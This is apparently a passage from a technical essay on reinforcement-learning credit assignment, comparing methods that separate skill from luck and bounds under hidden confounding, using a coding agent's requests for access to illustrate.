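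The method was tested in a game where the agent can pick up a key, then collects ten apples, and finally earns 1 for opening a door if it has the key. Each apple is worth 1 or 10 at random, so luck can change the total by up to 90, while the key changes it by 1. With the method, the agent learned quickly and consistently to pick up the key. With standard training, it needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door.

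For a coding agent, an engineer's skill could take the place of Megan in the example. The current policy decides whether to ask for access using only what it can see, so any hidden skill is independent of that choice once the visible situation is held fixed. But this independence fails in the pooled record of A and B, because the more competent version also asks more often. Φ also couldn't include whether the engineer granted access, since that depends on whether the agent asked. To interpret the results as counterfactuals, Mesnard and colleagues also assume that independence in the data means there is no causal link, rather than two effects that happen to cancel.

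Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the whole return into parts. They treat chance as the action of an imaginary second agent, called nature, which chooses each next situation. The return is then

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where V(s₀) is the expected return at the start, A is the advantage of the agent's action (skill), and B is how much better the next situation is than the average one after that action (luck). If an engineer grants half of the agent's requests and access has no value, B is zero whatever the engineer decides. If a value model overrates access by 0.24, a granted request instead counts as 0.12 of good luck and a refused one as 0.12 of bad luck.

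Pan and Schölkopf estimate V, A and B together from any policies' records, without needing to know how those policies chose their actions. In principle, this would credit policy B's success to its better edits and none of it to its access, much as ALOE's critic would. The proof requires records of every possible step and assumes that the recorded situation contains everything that affects what happens next. Hidden differences between engineers would break that assumption.

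In five simplified Atari games, correcting for the agent's actions improved results, and correcting for luck helped further in the games that involved chance. To estimate luck, the researchers had to train a separate model of what might happen next, which required more computation. For a coding agent, such a model would have to predict how engineers respond.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay an episode with some actions replaced. They keep the original chance events wherever the replay matches the original, and average each action's contribution over different sets of replacements. In one test, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. None of the earlier methods they compared gave fully correct credit in this kind of problem. Their method learned more reliably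 than the others when they added noise to the rewards, but several others did as well or better without noise.

The method assumes that chance events at different steps are independent, so a hidden cause that lasts the whole episode, such as an engineer's skill, would again be a problem. The credit also depends on which policy supplies the replacement actions. In a maze with a key and a locked door, nearly every step got similar credit when the replacements were random, but the steps after the door got almost none when the replacements came from a policy that could already navigate. A request for access could also get different credit depending on what the agent would have done instead. Replaying an episode is also much harder with an engineer who has already seen the result than it is in a game.

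### Bounds when competence is hidden

If a developer can't measure competence or vary access, it can still calculate how large the effect of access might be. Bruns-Smith limits the strength of the hidden cause with a number Γ. Here, Γ is the largest factor by which competence can multiply or divide the odds that an agent has access. Those odds are 1 to 4 for A, 4 to 1 for B and even overall, so Γ is 4.

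This limit gives a very wide range when applied to a single decision about access. With Γ at 4, the effect of access in the pooled record of A and B could be anywhere between −22.5 and +52.5 points. The range excludes zero only if Γ is below about 1.9, and a developer would need some reason from outside the record to believe Γ is that low.

The bounds for longer episodes depend on whether the hidden cause persists. In one of Bruns-Smith's benchmark tasks, a policy's estimated value was −15.7 assuming no confounding. When Bruns-Smith allowed confounding in the first step only, the lower bound was −16.0 under a method that assumes the hidden cause is drawn afresh at every step, and −64.5 under an existing method that allows the cause to persist. The two methods limit the hidden cause in slightly different ways, but the second bound was still too loose to use when both had the same Γ. Bruns-Smith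 concludes that persistent hidden causes probably need new methods. Since competence persists, even a modest experiment may be more useful than bounds. With 1,500 episodes in each group, randomizing access would narrow the 75-point range for A and B to about 7 points.
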